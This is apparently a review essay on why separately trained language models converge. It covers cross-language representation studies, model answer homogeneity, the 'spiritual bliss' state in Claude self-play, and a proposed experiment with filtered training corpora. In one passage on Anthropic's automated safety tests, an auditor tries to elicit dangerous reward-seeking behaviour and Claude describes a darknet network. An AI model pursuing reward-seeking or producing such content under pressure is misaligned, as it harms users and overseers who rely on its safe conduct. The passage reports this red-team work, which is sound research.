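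This experiment shows that shared abstract structure can be enough to make separately trained networks alike, at least when they have the same design. It doesn't show what that structure is in human languages. The upper levels could represent the world, or habits of thought and expression common to all languages.

### When the structure doesn't identify the words

Two languages can share a structure that doesn't determine which of their words correspond. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) show this with a single network that learned arithmetic in two languages. Each language had its own words for the numbers 0 to 112, and sums wrapped around at 113, as hours do at 12.

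Suppose we rename every number x in a sum as kx + δ, and every answer x as kx + 2δ. All the sums remain correct, because

(ka + δ) + (kb + δ) = k(a + b) + 2δ

There are 12,656 ways to choose k and δ, so addition alone doesn't determine which word in the second language means seven. When the network learned only addition, its representations of the same answer in the two languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.015. When it also learned to pick the larger of two numbers, the similarity rose to 0.843, because only the correct matching of words preserves both tasks.

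The circle of months has a similar ambiguity. If we move every month one place around the circle, the intervals between them stay the same. Other information has to fix the position of December, such as how often "ski" occurs near the word "December".

Studies of human vocabulary fit this idea fairly well. *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) compared the semantic neighbours of 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. Words for numbers, quantities and family relations matched best. These words have strict relations to one another, which could be what identifies them. Words for natural kinds, common actions and artefacts matched much less well. Languages with closer histories, locations and cultures matched better.

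Words for quantities match better across languages than words for plants and animals, which we might not expect if vocabulary just mirrored the physical world. This also complicates the earlier finding by Lewis and colleagues that concrete meanings vary less between languages than abstract ones. Numbers and family relations are fairly abstract, so how tightly a group of words is organised may matter as well as how concrete they are.

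*On the universal structure of human lexical semantics* (Youn et al., 2016) gives the universal reading more support. The study used dictionaries to find concepts that share a word in some languages, such as "moon" and "month". These links formed a similar pattern across different groups of languages, largely independent of geography and environment. But the study covered a small set of basic concepts, mostly natural ones, so it doesn't show whether more cultural ideas also have a universal pattern.

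A harder test is to match two languages' word embeddings by shape alone, without a dictionary. In *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018) found that a leading method did much worse on languages with many word forms, such as Finnish. Even with the same two languages, it did much worse when the two collections of text covered different subjects or the embeddings were trained with different algorithms.

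Zhou and colleagues fitted their rotations using thousands of translated sentences, so the rotations don't overturn this result. Two maps can be similar enough to align using known translations, yet too different to align without them.

### One story in three languages

Human listeners provide another comparison, because their agreement can't come from shared training data, as models' agreement can. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* uses brain scans of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in their native English, Chinese or French.

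The researchers began with three language models, each trained on one of these languages. They learned a rotation between each pair of models from half of the book's sentences and tested it on the other half. The correlation between matching sentences was only 0.115 higher than for untrained models, and 0.154 higher at the best layers. This result is much weaker than the Goldfish one, perhaps because about 825 sentences are too few to determine a rotation in 768 dimensions.

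Next, they learned to predict each listener's brain activity from the model of that listener's language. They compared these predictions with the brain activity of people who had heard the story in another language. Predictions based on English speakers also worked for Chinese and French speakers, in nearly the same brain regions. They worked slightly less well in the regions that process sound, as expected for languages that sound different.

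The researchers give two reasons for the convergence. First, brains and language models both represent meaning as patterns across many units, a format that can hold abstract content in any language. Second, people everywhere learn to communicate in a shared world, with similar needs and social structures. Most communities have families, for example, so their languages have some concept of a parent.

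All the listeners heard the same story, in translations meant to preserve its meaning, so the study is good evidence that people represent the same content similarly in different languages. It is much weaker evidence that they would come up with the same content unprompted, as the models do when they all choose a river.

### Answers in 13 languages

Davey and colleagues compared open-ended answers from 23 openly available models. They gave each model 30 prompts in each of 13 languages and collected 50 answers per prompt. Volunteers had written about three answers to each prompt. The average similarity was 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people.

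This difference can't come from just a few closely related models. The models came from five families, and even the least similar pair of families averaged 0.717. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 scored above the human figure, and the other eight all included one of two very small models that often wrote gibberish in languages other than English.

Length may explain some of the difference. The models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and the people's 585. A single model repeated itself more than people repeated each other, and the researchers found that shortening the answers barely changed that gap. They didn't report the same check for different models, or repeat that comparison with another embedding model.

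In Basque, people's answers were more alike than different models' answers. The models tend to write Basque poorly, so some of the differences between their answers may have been mistakes. Each language also had its own prompts, and the Basque ones may have left people less room to differ. With 30 prompts and about three human answers to each, the reversal is weak evidence about the Basque language itself.

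Davey and colleagues also looked for what predicts a loss of variety in a given language, measured as how much more similar one model's repeated answers are than different people's answers. The best predictor was how well the model translated English sentences into that language. When translation quality was one standard deviation higher, the loss was 0.036 to 0.039 greater. The size of the language's Wikipedia, the complexity of its word forms and the number of tokens needed to write it did not reliably predict the loss.

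Translation quality varies between models within a language, so the researchers had more than 200 combinations of model and language to analyse. Wikipedia size and word complexity have only one value per language, so an effect of either would be hard to detect with about a dozen languages. When the researchers averaged over the models in each language, the relation between translation quality and repetition disappeared too (a rank correlation of 0.06). Translation quality therefore helps to predict which models repeat themselves, but not in which languages they do so most. The result also doesn't show that better models agree more with one another.

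All 23 models are multilingual and had been post-trained, so their agreement doesn't show whether models trained on separate text collections in different languages would also agree.

### Which reading of "language itself" fits best?

The evidence on internal maps counts against the view that only English produces convergence. The Chinese and Portuguese models, built by separate groups and not trained to model English, scored 0.69 on translated sentences, compared with 0.18 on shuffled ones. The universal reading and the world account both predict this agreement for the broad structure of meaning, and these experiments do not clearly favour either. The online-record reading also remains possible, since the training collections probably cover many of the same topics.

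The finer structure seems more specific to each language or group of related languages. Maps match better between related languages and best within one language, and single words match less well than whole sentences. A model's choice between a river and a thief probably depends on this finer structure and on the output layer, so the broad match between languages is not a reason to expect that every language would lead a model to choose the river.

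To learn whether models trained on different languages give similar answers, researchers would need to ask monolingual models open-ended questions, and none of these studies did. A model trained only on Chinese might represent time as similar to flowing water, as an English model does, but still prefer to compare time to an arrow when asked for a metaphor.

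## Where do long conversations between models end up?

The river majority is a mode rather than an attractor. The word "attractor" became common in discussions of language models because of a different experiment, in which Anthropic let copies of its model Claude talk to each other. If conversations between other companies' models drifted to the same place, the models would share an attractor in the strict sense, which would be a striking example in favor of the language explanation.

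### The spiritual bliss state

Anthropic described the experiment in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, its report on tests of the new model. The researchers connected two copies of the model, a set-up known as self-play, and gave them a short, open-ended prompt, such as "You have complete freedom".

In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies quickly turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then moved on to profuse thanks and spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations were about themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or nearly empty messages. The copies almost never mentioned supernatural beings, but they often discussed ideas associated with Buddhism and other Eastern traditions. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

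The table shows some of the word counts from 200 conversations of 30 turns each.

| Word | Average uses per conversation | Conversations that contain it | Most uses in one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| consciousness | 95.7 | 100% | 553 |
| dance | 60.0 | 99% | 531 |
| eternal | 53.8 | 99.5% | 342 |
| love | 52.8 | 95% | 411 |
| universe | 37.6 | 99% | 267 |

Anthropic's full list also includes "every", "always" and "feel", which would turn up in almost any long conversation. "Dance" and "eternal" are better evidence, because few ordinary conversations use either word 50 times. But Anthropic gives no counts from conversations with people for comparison.

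Some averages mostly reflect very few conversations. The spiral emoji averages 15 uses per conversation, but it appears in only 16.5% of them, and a single conversation contains 2,725 of the roughly 3,000 spirals in the whole set, or about 91%.

The figure of 90% to 100% covers conversations that turned to consciousness or the copies' own existence, not those that ended in bliss. Ko and Geiping, for example, mistakenly apply it to the whole progression from philosophy to symbols. When Anthropic later counted how conversations ended, it found the bliss pattern in 32% of those between copies of Opus 4.1, the next version.

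An attractor has to draw in conversations from many starting points, but these 200 all started from much the same invitation. Better evidence comes from Anthropic's automated safety tests, which gave the model a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13% of those conversations reached the same state within 50 turns. In one that did, an auditor tried to elicit dangerous reward-seeking behaviour, and Claude went from describing a darknet network to writing "The gateless gate stands open." A constant 0.3% chance of entering the state on each turn would be enough to produce the 13%.

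The state also depends on how the researchers run the conversation. When they let the copies end it, the copies did so after about seven turns, typically after they had discussed philosophy and thanked each other, but before they turned to anything spiritual.

### Do other companies' models end up there?

Lopez-Sola and colleagues, who gave assistants a questionnaire about the world, also had each of seven models talk to a copy of itself. Each conversation had 60 messages and opened with "Hello!". In the standard prompt, they told each copy that it was an AI agent talking to another AI agent, and that it could explore anything that "calls to you".

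The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the conversations 14 messages at a time and assign each set one of six phases. They counted the last two, "spiritual/meditative convergence" and "symbolic compression", as bliss. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B reached these phases in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. xAI's Grok 4.3, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly stayed in earlier phases.

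Models from four companies reached something like bliss, so the cause is unlikely to be peculiar to Anthropic. However, the method may overstate the agreement between them. The researchers based their phases on earlier work by Recursive Labs on the same phenomenon. *Mapping Claude's Spiritual Bliss Attractor*, a preprint shared on a forum, presents a similar six-phase progression. A judge that has to assign every conversation to a phase leading to bliss can't record that one was heading elsewhere. The label "symbolic compression" might also cover an exchange of thumbs-up emoji with nothing spiritual about it.

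The results of Lopez-Sola and colleagues make it hard to accept their suggestion that the attractor comes from the dynamics of dialogue itself and not from any particular model or prompt. They argue that models reach it from different starting points, but the conversations all opened with the same greeting, and three of the seven models mostly failed to reach it. When the researchers embedded the messages, each model's conversations ended in their own cluster, with some overlap between models. Models that share the theme apparently still express it in different ways, much as their single answers have similar content but different presentation.

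Ko and Geiping found endpoints specific to each model, but their models debated 20 controversial topics, such as social policies, which were unlikely to lead to talk of cosmic unity. Ko and Geiping also subtracted each topic's average embedding before comparing the conversations, so their endpoints mainly reflect how a model argues. Two models could argue differently about policy and still drift to the same theme when they have no topic.

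One of their measures is also weaker than it looks. It compares how spread out a model's endpoints are with how far they lie from the endpoints of the nearest other model. Let V_A and V_B be the average squared distances of the two models' endpoints from their own centres, and let D be the distance between the centres. The score then simplifies to

S = 1 + (V_B + D²) / V_A

Ko and Geiping treat scores above 1 as a sign that a model has its own region. But the formula gives more than 1 for any two models whose endpoints vary at all, and 2 for two clusters with the same centre and spread. Gemini Flash's 4.08 probably reflects a real separation, but four of the eight models score below 2, and NVIDIA's Nemotron scores only 1.50. Their other checks are more convincing. Selected models returned to similar regions when the researchers repeated the debates with three random seeds, and models still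 separated when neither copy had a side to defend.

The models also behaved differently in easily described ways. A judge model rated each turn from 0 to 1 on several traits. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.33 for commenting on the conversation itself, well above every other model. Grok 4.1 scored only 0.12 for agreement, while Nemotron scored 0.84. The models differed in content as well as style, since they settled on different opinions when they had no assigned sides. Grok was more supportive of the statements under debate, and Haiku was slightly opposed.

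When two different models debated each other, their endpoints were on average 23.6% closer together than when each model debated a copy of itself. Measured along the line between the two models' usual endpoints, GPT-4.1 nano moved an average of 67% of the way toward its partner, while Haiku moved 27%. If all models were heading toward the same endpoint, they would have ended up much closer together, although 20 turns may be too few to reach it.

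Open-ended conversations can also end in something other than bliss. In informal tests in early 2026, copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tended to design systems and procedures and revise them repeatedly. With an open-ended prompt, banning frameworks and protocols only delayed this. When asked to talk about rock climbing, the copies stayed on the subject but ended up repeating the same few lines about how gyms grade their routes. Released versions of OLMo covered varied subjects and had no consistent endpoint, though some conversations ended in long loops of farewells. These tests used only a handful of conversations per model, but the results weaken the case that every model drifts to one theme.

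### The same language, different endings

The clearest comparison is between successive versions of Claude. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) reports on 200 self-play conversations for each of several models. Every conversation lasted 30 turns and began with some version of "You may act freely in this open-ended context". The table gives the most common main topic and one frequent type of ending. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a secondary summary, estimated the two figures marked "about" from Anthropic's charts.

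| Model | Most common main topic | How conversations ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness, 72% | No figure given |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness, about 35% | No figure given |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness, no figure given | Spiritual bliss, 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself, 50% | Exchanges of emoji, about 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No figure given | Single emoji, 66% |
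| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performative aspects of the exchange, 46% | Single emoji, 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty, 50% | Circular talk about being unable to finish, 55% |

Consciousness was the main topic in fewer than 5% of conversations between copies of Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview, and Anthropic found no bliss endings from the 4.5 generation onward. Emoji use also fell, from an average of 1,306 per conversation for Opus 4.1 to 0.2 for Opus 4.5.

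English can't have changed much between these releases. If the statistics of language alone determined where a conversation ends, replacing one version of Claude with the next should have made little difference. The endings did change, so the strong form of the language explanation fails for this behaviour.

The comparison can't show what did cause the change, because a developer may alter the training data, model size and post-training between releases. The newer models may also have learned from articles about the bliss state, which could have made them more or less likely to repeat it. Different endings don't prove that the models have very different preferences, because a small change in how often a conversation leaves a theme can greatly change how much time it spends on that theme.

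The topic labels probably exaggerate the change. Mythos Preview often opens by asking the other copy what its experience is like and whether it can answer without rehearsed phrases. Anthropic labels this as uncertainty, but its earlier count for Opus 4 would surely have included it, since that count covered any exploration of the copies' existence and experience. This difference in counting also explains why consciousness came up in nearly all of Opus 4's conversations but was the main topic in only about a third. Claude's interest in its own nature seems to have lasted through several generations, even though the way its conversations end has changed several times.

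Anthropic's results also conflict with those of Lopez-Sola and colleagues, who found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 does reach bliss. Different definitions may be part of the reason. Anthropic looked for long runs of celebratory emoji, infinity symbols and affirmations in capital letters, whereas Lopez-Sola and colleagues also counted quiet meditative exchanges. But the broader definition isn't the full explanation, because their judge placed Haiku 4.5 mostly in the earlier phases, even though many of its conversations in Anthropic's test collapsed into emoji. Their prompt may also matter, since it tells the copies that they are both AIs. Running both prompts on the same model and scoring the results with both definitions would show how much each matters.

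### A small bias, repeated

In *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), the blogger Scott Alexander compares the Claude conversations to chains of AI-generated images that usually end in caricatures of Black people. He argues that repetition amplifies a small bias in both cases. As Ko and Geiping summarise his account, each copy of Claude reflects its partner's positive tendencies back slightly more strongly, and the effect compounds over many turns.

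Small changes between replies can compound quickly. Suppose we could measure the warmth of a reply, and each reply were 5% warmer than the last. After 30 replies, the conversation would be about 4.3 times as warm as at the start (1.05³⁰). If each reply were 5% cooler instead, warmth would fall to about a fifth of its original level (0.95³⁰).

This fits the gradual progression from philosophy to gratitude and then bliss, and it explains why conversations that end after seven turns don't reach bliss. It also allows different models to end up in different places, since each would amplify its own bias.

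This flexibility is also a weakness, because after the fact we can find a small bias to explain almost any ending. To test the account, researchers would have to measure a model's bias in single replies and use it to predict the ending. The evidence so far is not encouraging. When Perez and colleagues passed texts along chains of models, the first step did not reliably predict later ones. Ko and Geiping found that models debating themselves did not simply push their initial opinions to greater extremes. Some tendencies may compound while others level off, and Alexander's account would need to explain which tendencies compound.

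It also leaves open whether the bias comes from the language, from particular documents or from post-training that rewards friendly answers.

### The pull of the assistant character

Another explanation concerns the "assistant" character that post-training creates. Ko and Geiping describe an argument by the blogger Nostalgebraist that this fictional character is underspecified, and that a model fills it in with patterns from both pretraining and post-training. A human's requests give the character something to do, but when two assistants talk without a task, each offers to follow the other's lead, and the conversation has only their shared habits to build on.

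Anthropic's observations of conversations between copies of Claude fit this well. In some, the copies began by inventing a small task to do together, but this structure faded within a few turns. They then either tried to end the exchange or drifted into repetitive loops. An assistant also normally answers every message, so neither copy can end the conversation by not replying. In one conversation, two copies of Mythos Preview both announced that they would stop replying, then kept exchanging goodbyes and emoji. This set-up produces such loops in any model that always replies, whatever language it learned.

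Character also explains the differences between models better than language does. Companies give their assistants different characters and revise them between releases, so we would expect endings to vary by company and version. Haiku 4.5 tended to comment on the conversation in both Anthropic's open-ended conversations and Ko and Geiping's debates. The two teams used different prompts, so this habit probably comes from the model.

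In the informal tests of OLMo's intermediate versions, copies from the fine-tuning stage often repeated the same polite paragraphs word for word. At a late stage of reinforcement learning, four of five conversations ended in short meditative messages about waiting and simply being. These versions started from the same pretraining, so later training must have influenced how the conversations ended, but five conversations are too few to measure how much.

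It is less obvious why the characters of assistants from four companies would lead to spiritual themes in particular. Lopez-Sola and colleagues acknowledge that their models share pretraining text, similar post-training methods and what they call "distillation ancestry", meaning that some learned from the outputs of others. Any of these could give different assistants a common character. Transcripts of Claude in this state were also public before Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and DeepSeek V4 Flash came out, so those models may have learned directly from them.

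### A theme already present in human writing

The remaining explanation is closest to the language hypothesis. A commenter on Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post compared the drift to a pattern on Wikipedia, where starting from a random article and repeatedly clicking the first link usually leads to the article on philosophy. Perhaps human writing has a similar structure, so that any conversation without a purpose tends to move toward big abstract questions.

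This would explain the content of the endings better than the other accounts do. A bias toward warmth doesn't by itself explain why the models use Sanskrit, but human writing often places gratitude, silence and the unity of all things together, especially in religious and meditative texts. People have also written a lot of fiction and philosophy about whether machines are conscious. A model continuing a conversation between two AIs could easily pick up that theme, particularly if the prompt says that both speakers are AIs.

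But the structure of human writing is not enough to explain why GPT-5.2 ended up designing procedures, or why Claude's endings changed from one generation to the next. The Wikipedia comparison helps explain both. Readers reach philosophy because of the links in the articles and because they always click the first one. If they always clicked the last link, they might end up somewhere else, even with the same articles. In this comparison, language supplies the links between ideas, and training does much to determine which ones a model follows.

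On this view, language would limit how conversations can end but wouldn't determine which ending a model reaches. Every model that had learned English could reach the theme of spiritual unity, even if it rarely did. One way to check would be to have copies of GPT-5.2 continue a Claude transcript about cosmic unity from the middle. If they stayed on the theme for hundreds of turns, GPT-5.2 conversations would also be able to settle there, though they seldom reach it on their own. If they soon returned to designing procedures, GPT-5.2 would be able to discuss the theme but wouldn't settle on it.

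## What experiment could separate the explanations?

Comparing commercial models can't separate the explanations, because any two of them may share documents, training methods and chatbot text all at once. Researchers who train small models from scratch can control these factors and change one at a time.

### Seven pairs of models

The training text should date from before ChatGPT's release, so that it contains little or no chatbot output. The researchers divide a large collection of English web pages into two halves, A and B. They assign each website entirely to one half, because pages from the same site often repeat each other. They also delete long passages that appear in both halves.

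They also need two training recipes, which could differ in architecture and in the examples that teach a model to answer requests. The two models in each pair start from different random weights. The table shows whether they should agree more than the null baseline if only one of the explanations were correct.

| Pair of models | Language explanation | Shared text | Shared recipe | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
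| 1. Same documents, same recipe | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2. Halves A and B, same recipe | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 3. Separate documents from different periods, regions or genres, same recipe | Yes on the English reading, less so on the online-record reading | No | Yes | No |
| 4. Separate documents in different languages, same recipe | Only on the universal reading | No | Yes | No |
| 5. Same documents, different recipes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
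| 6. Halves A and B, same recipe, each with different samples of one chatbot's output added | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 7. Halves A and B, different recipes | Yes | No | No | No |

Pair 1 shows whether the experiment works. If two models trained on the same documents by the same recipe don't agree, they are probably too small or the prompts are unsuitable, and we can't learn anything from the other pairs.

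Pair 7 is the strongest test of the language explanation, because no other explanation predicts agreement there. It can also reveal a case that changing one factor at a time would miss. Shared documents and a shared recipe could each be enough to produce agreement. Pairs 2 and 5 would then both agree, and agreement would fall only in pair 7, where both factors are absent.

The world account and the universal reading both predict agreement in every row, so this design can't separate them. If several causes contribute, agreement won't be simply present or absent, so the researchers would compare how much it falls from one pair to the next.

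### Removing the river

Splitting the web in half doesn't remove a stock phrase, since many sites in each half will call time a river. To test the phrase's effect, researchers need a counterfactual corpus, a copy of the real text with one thing changed. The obvious change is to delete every sentence that compares time to a river and keep everything else about time and about rivers.

However, this deletion also raises the other metaphors' shares. In the invented poetry archive, 45% of the metaphors for time used a river and 25% used a thief. Without the rivers, the thief's share rises to 25/55, or 45%. A model that learned the edited archive perfectly would use the thief most often and never use the river, even if every remaining sentence about time made it sound like flowing water. So if the river lost its lead, we couldn't conclude that the stock phrase had caused that lead.

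A better version deletes every explicit comparison of time to anything from the training text, but keeps metaphors about other topics so that models still learn what a metaphor is. The text then contains no direct examples that favour one metaphor for time over another. If the models still compare time to a river more often than to other things, they must have learned to do so indirectly, for example through the verbs that time and rivers share.

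The last version also breaks up those shared contexts without changing how often any word occurs. Researchers could do this by exchanging words between sentences, so that "time flows" and "the engine hums" become "time hums" and "the engine flows". In the earlier table of invented counts, "time" occurs 40 times with "flow" and 80 times with "swift", compared with 10 times each expected by chance. Exchanging 100 of those words for words outside the table brings both counts down to 10, and the cosine similarity between "time" and "river" falls from 0.94 to 0.20.

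| Version of the corpus | If surrounding structure causes the preference | If explicit comparisons cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | River leads | River leads |
| Random sentences removed, matched for length and word frequency | River leads | River leads |
| River comparisons removed | River may lose its lead | River disappears |
| All comparisons for time removed | River leads | No clear favourite |
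| All comparisons removed and shared contexts broken up | No clear favourite | No clear favourite |

Researchers could also run the test in reverse by adding an invented word to the training data. They could insert a few thousand sentences in which "blick" flows, runs dry and carries things away, but is never compared to anything. If models trained on separate halves of the web both complete "blick is a" with "river", the metaphor cannot have come from any document. But these sentences might make a blick look like a kind of river, so they would also need to give it properties that no river has, such as being late or being wasted.

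### How well has filtering worked so far?

The closest precedent uses word embeddings. In *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) tested analogies such as "Paris is to France as Berlin is to Germany". For each relation, they removed every sentence that contained both words of a known pair, such as "Lisbon" and "Portugal", and trained new embeddings. Average accuracy on one set of analogies fell from 51.9% to 43.7%.

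They then replaced each removed sentence with two others, each containing one word of the pair, to keep the word counts roughly the same. Accuracy was 43.9%, so the small loss came from the missing pairings, not from fewer examples of each word. The loss varied a lot between relations. When sentences were removed without replacement, accuracy on family words such as "king" and "queen" fell only from 91.1% to 85.0%, but on a large set of world capitals it fell from 49.4% to 31.3%.

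Karkada and colleagues explain why embeddings can survive such deletions. Removing the counts between the 12 months changes only 144 cells in a table of 25,000 by 25,000. An embedding with 1,000 dimensions has to compress that table, so it keeps the broad seasonal pattern and in effect fills in the missing cells. If it had as many dimensions as words, it could reproduce the gap exactly. By the same logic, a larger language model might reproduce a deletion more accurately than a small one, so researchers should run the counterfactual test on models of more than one size.

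In *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize*, a study of grammar, Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) removed particular constructions from language models' training text and found that the models could still learn them from indirect evidence. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports that accuracy generally fell only slightly, and argues that the models can't have succeeded by memorising examples alone.

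Such filters can be quite precise. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) parsed every sentence automatically and removed those that matched a rule, such as questions whose subject has a relative clause. The researchers deliberately made the rules too broad, accepting the loss of some harmless sentences, and then checked a random sample of the filtered text by hand. The filters for two constructions removed only 0.22% and 0.067% of the sentences.

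Finding the indirect evidence is harder, because nobody knows in advance which sentences matter. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, estimated this for 15 grammatical constructions with influence functions, which approximate how a model would change if one training sentence were missing:

change in preference ≈ (1/N) × qᵀH⁻¹g

N is the number of training sentences, g is the gradient of the model's loss on the sentence, and q is the gradient of the preference under study. H describes how the average loss curves around the trained weights. A sentence has a large influence if learning from it moves the weights in a direction that affects the preference.

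After filtering out direct examples of a construction, Dai and colleagues removed the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the text, and retrained the model from scratch. On test sentences not used in the selection, accuracy fell by 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points more than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency, with a median of about 12 points. Removing the influential sentences for one construction barely affected accuracy on the others, with a median loss of 0.3 points.

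For the five constructions with enough direct examples to compare, removing 60,000 direct examples did less damage than removing 60,000 indirect ones. The comparison isn't quite fair, because many direct examples stayed in the text. The largest losses were also mostly on constructions the models had barely learned in the first place.

Researchers could use the same method to find what makes models favor the metaphor "Time is a river". They would compare its probability with that of "Time is a thief", instead of comparing a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, and see which other sentences make "Time is a river" more likely. This may work less well than it does for grammar, because almost any sentence contains some grammar, while few have anything to do with time and rivers.

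### What to measure

The researchers should choose the prompts before they collect any answers, as Schaeffer and colleagues did with their 12 topics, but use far more than 12. They should also ask in more than one format, because when Fortier and colleagues switched from "time is a [vehicle]" to "Like [vehicle], time is", the most common metaphors were similar but less dominant. Example metaphors are best left out of the prompts, because examples about nature drew Fortier and colleagues' base model toward mist, seeds and fog.

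Very small models may not write coherent metaphors. Researchers can still give each model the words "time is a" and compare the probabilities it assigns to a fixed list of vehicles. This needs no labelling or post-training, but it misses any vehicle that isn't on the list.

For free-form answers, the main measure should be the idea each answer expresses, with embeddings second. A language model could do most of the labelling, but Schaeffer and colleagues warn that model judges prefer text that resembles their own, so people should also label a sample without knowing which model wrote each answer. Schaeffer and colleagues also mention a classifier trained on people's judgments of whether two answers are really different. It scored 0.81 on a scale where chance is 0.5. Cosine similarity scored about 0.73, but on different data.

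The researchers also need separate scores for repetition within a model and agreement across models. With p_i and q_i as the two models' probabilities for idea i, one useful score is

S = Σp_i·q_i / √(Σp_i² × Σq_i²)

S is 1 when two models have identical probabilities, however varied their answers are. In the earlier sharpening example, models A and B gave the same answer only about 25% of the time, but their S was 0.99 because their probabilities were already nearly the same. It makes sense to report both measures, since users would notice the match rate and S is closer to what the language explanation predicts.

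The null baseline should account for models that use the same few metaphors for everything. If two models call every topic a journey, their answers about time will match even if neither has learned anything about time. Comparing one model's answers about time with the other's answers about topics such as hope and friendship shows how often this happens. For embeddings, the baseline should compare answers to the same prompt that express different ideas.

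Finally, people need to answer the same prompts, because their answers can be very uniform too. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of completing "as busy as a". To keep out chatbot text, they recommend attention checks and a way to verify who wrote each answer. Having people write by hand in a supervised room would be slower but more reliable.

### How many prompts?

The sample size here is the number of prompts, not the number of answers. Fifty answers about time give a precise estimate of how two models treat time, but they are evidence about only one topic.

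The base models tested by Fortier and colleagues give a rough idea of how much agreement varies between topics. If we count only matches on a shared favourite, OLMo and Qwen agree in 65% of pairs for time, 24% for language, 11% for doubt, and 0% for both nostalgia and hope. The standard deviation of these five figures is about 27 percentage points.

Suppose the difference between two conditions, such as pairs 1 and 2, varies from prompt to prompt by the same amount. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true average difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers need

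n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.27² / δ²

prompts. For a difference of 10 points, that is 58 prompts. For 5 points it is 229. With only 12 topics, they could reliably detect nothing smaller than about 22 points. The estimate of 27 comes from just five topics, so a pilot study should check it first.

More prompts don't make up for having too few models. With only one model per condition, any difference might come from the random starting weights or the order of the training text. Dai and colleagues trained five reference models and gave each edited version the same starting weights and text order as its original, which removes much of this noise. Even if the edits had no effect, all five pairs would differ in a given direction one time in 32 by chance. A test that allows for either direction needs at least six pairs to bring that probability below 5%.

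### Testing for an attractor

Running the same models in a loop could show whether language leads to a shared attractor. In each round, the model adds a passage and a program drops the oldest one. Even base models can be used, because the loop only requires a model to continue text.

The starting texts should cover a few hundred unrelated subjects, and some should already be on the suspected attractor theme. The loop has to run until it no longer matters where a text began. In the earlier example, conversations entered a theme at 2% per turn and left it at 0.2%. After t turns, the share of conversations on the theme differs by 0.978^t between those that started on it and those that didn't. This gap takes about 135 turns to fall below 5 percentage points, while Anthropic's experiments ran for 30 turns.

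Once a loop has settled, the researchers replace the current text with a passage on something else, such as tax law or plumbing, and track which subjects follow. With those rates, half the loops should be back on the theme within about 35 turns. If a theme merely lasts a long time once it comes up, the loops will move to other subjects and seldom return. The program must delete all the earlier text when it inserts the new passage, because otherwise the model could return to the theme just because it can still read about it.

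The researchers then compare endpoints across models, using labels that don't assume any particular ending. If two models end in the same place only when they begin with the same text, the starting text explains the match. If each model always ends in one place but the places differ, each has its own attractor. Two models share an attractor only if they end in the same place from different starting texts. The language explanation requires this to happen in pair 7 as well.

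### Where the design is weakest

Small models may behave differently from commercial ones, and the smallest that Fehlauer and colleagues compared never reconverged. Pair 1 would reveal this problem but not solve it, so at least two model sizes are necessary. An increase in agreement from the smaller size to the larger would matter more than the level of agreement at the smaller size. The number of passes over the training text also matters. Dai and colleagues made 40 passes over theirs, and Zhao and colleagues showed in artificial languages that semantic structure can fade over many passes. Testing several saved versions from each run would show whether it had faded in this experiment.

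A filter that searches only for "river" would also miss the line "Time, like an ever-rolling stream" from an old English hymn, so it has to cover streams, currents and tides too. Checking a random sample by hand isn't enough for a phrase this rare. If a check of 300 sentences about time finds no remaining comparisons, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 10,000 comparisons in a million such sentences. Checking only the sentences that mention both time and water would be more efficient.

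Two halves of the web will still contain quotations from the same poems and proverbs, even after the researchers remove long shared passages. The counterfactual corpus deals with this for explicit metaphors, but the verbs shared by halves A and B could also have come from the same hymns and speeches. Comparing collections from different periods or regions would reduce this overlap, but it would also change the kind of source.

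Post-training is the hardest part to make independent. Even in their small experiment, Fortier and colleagues used metaphors written by Claude and chose the saved version that another model scored highest. Two separate groups of people could write the examples instead, and the researchers could choose the version that best predicts unseen text. But both groups would know what a helpful answer looks like, so they may well write similar examples. With the fixed list of vehicles, the researchers can compare the base models too. If the base models in pair 7 already agree, the post-training examples can't be the reason.

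### What would count against the language explanation?

Suppose the null baseline is a 10% match rate and the models in pair 1 match 40% of the time. If the strong claim is right, pair 7 should also match close to 40% of the time. With 229 prompts, the margin of error is about 3.5 points. If pair 7 matched 11% of the time, its true rate would probably be below 15%, so at most about a sixth of the 30-point excess would remain without shared documents or a shared recipe. The strong claim would then be wrong, at least for models of that size. A result of 25% would mean that language contributes to the agreement but isn't enough to produce all of it.

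The counterfactual corpus would also count against the explanation if the river lost its lead once all explicit comparisons for time were removed. That result would mean that the diffuse structure of English does not make models choose the river. A supporter could correctly answer that common phrases are part of the statistics of language too, but this leaves a much less interesting hypothesis, in which models repeat a comparison because people often write it.

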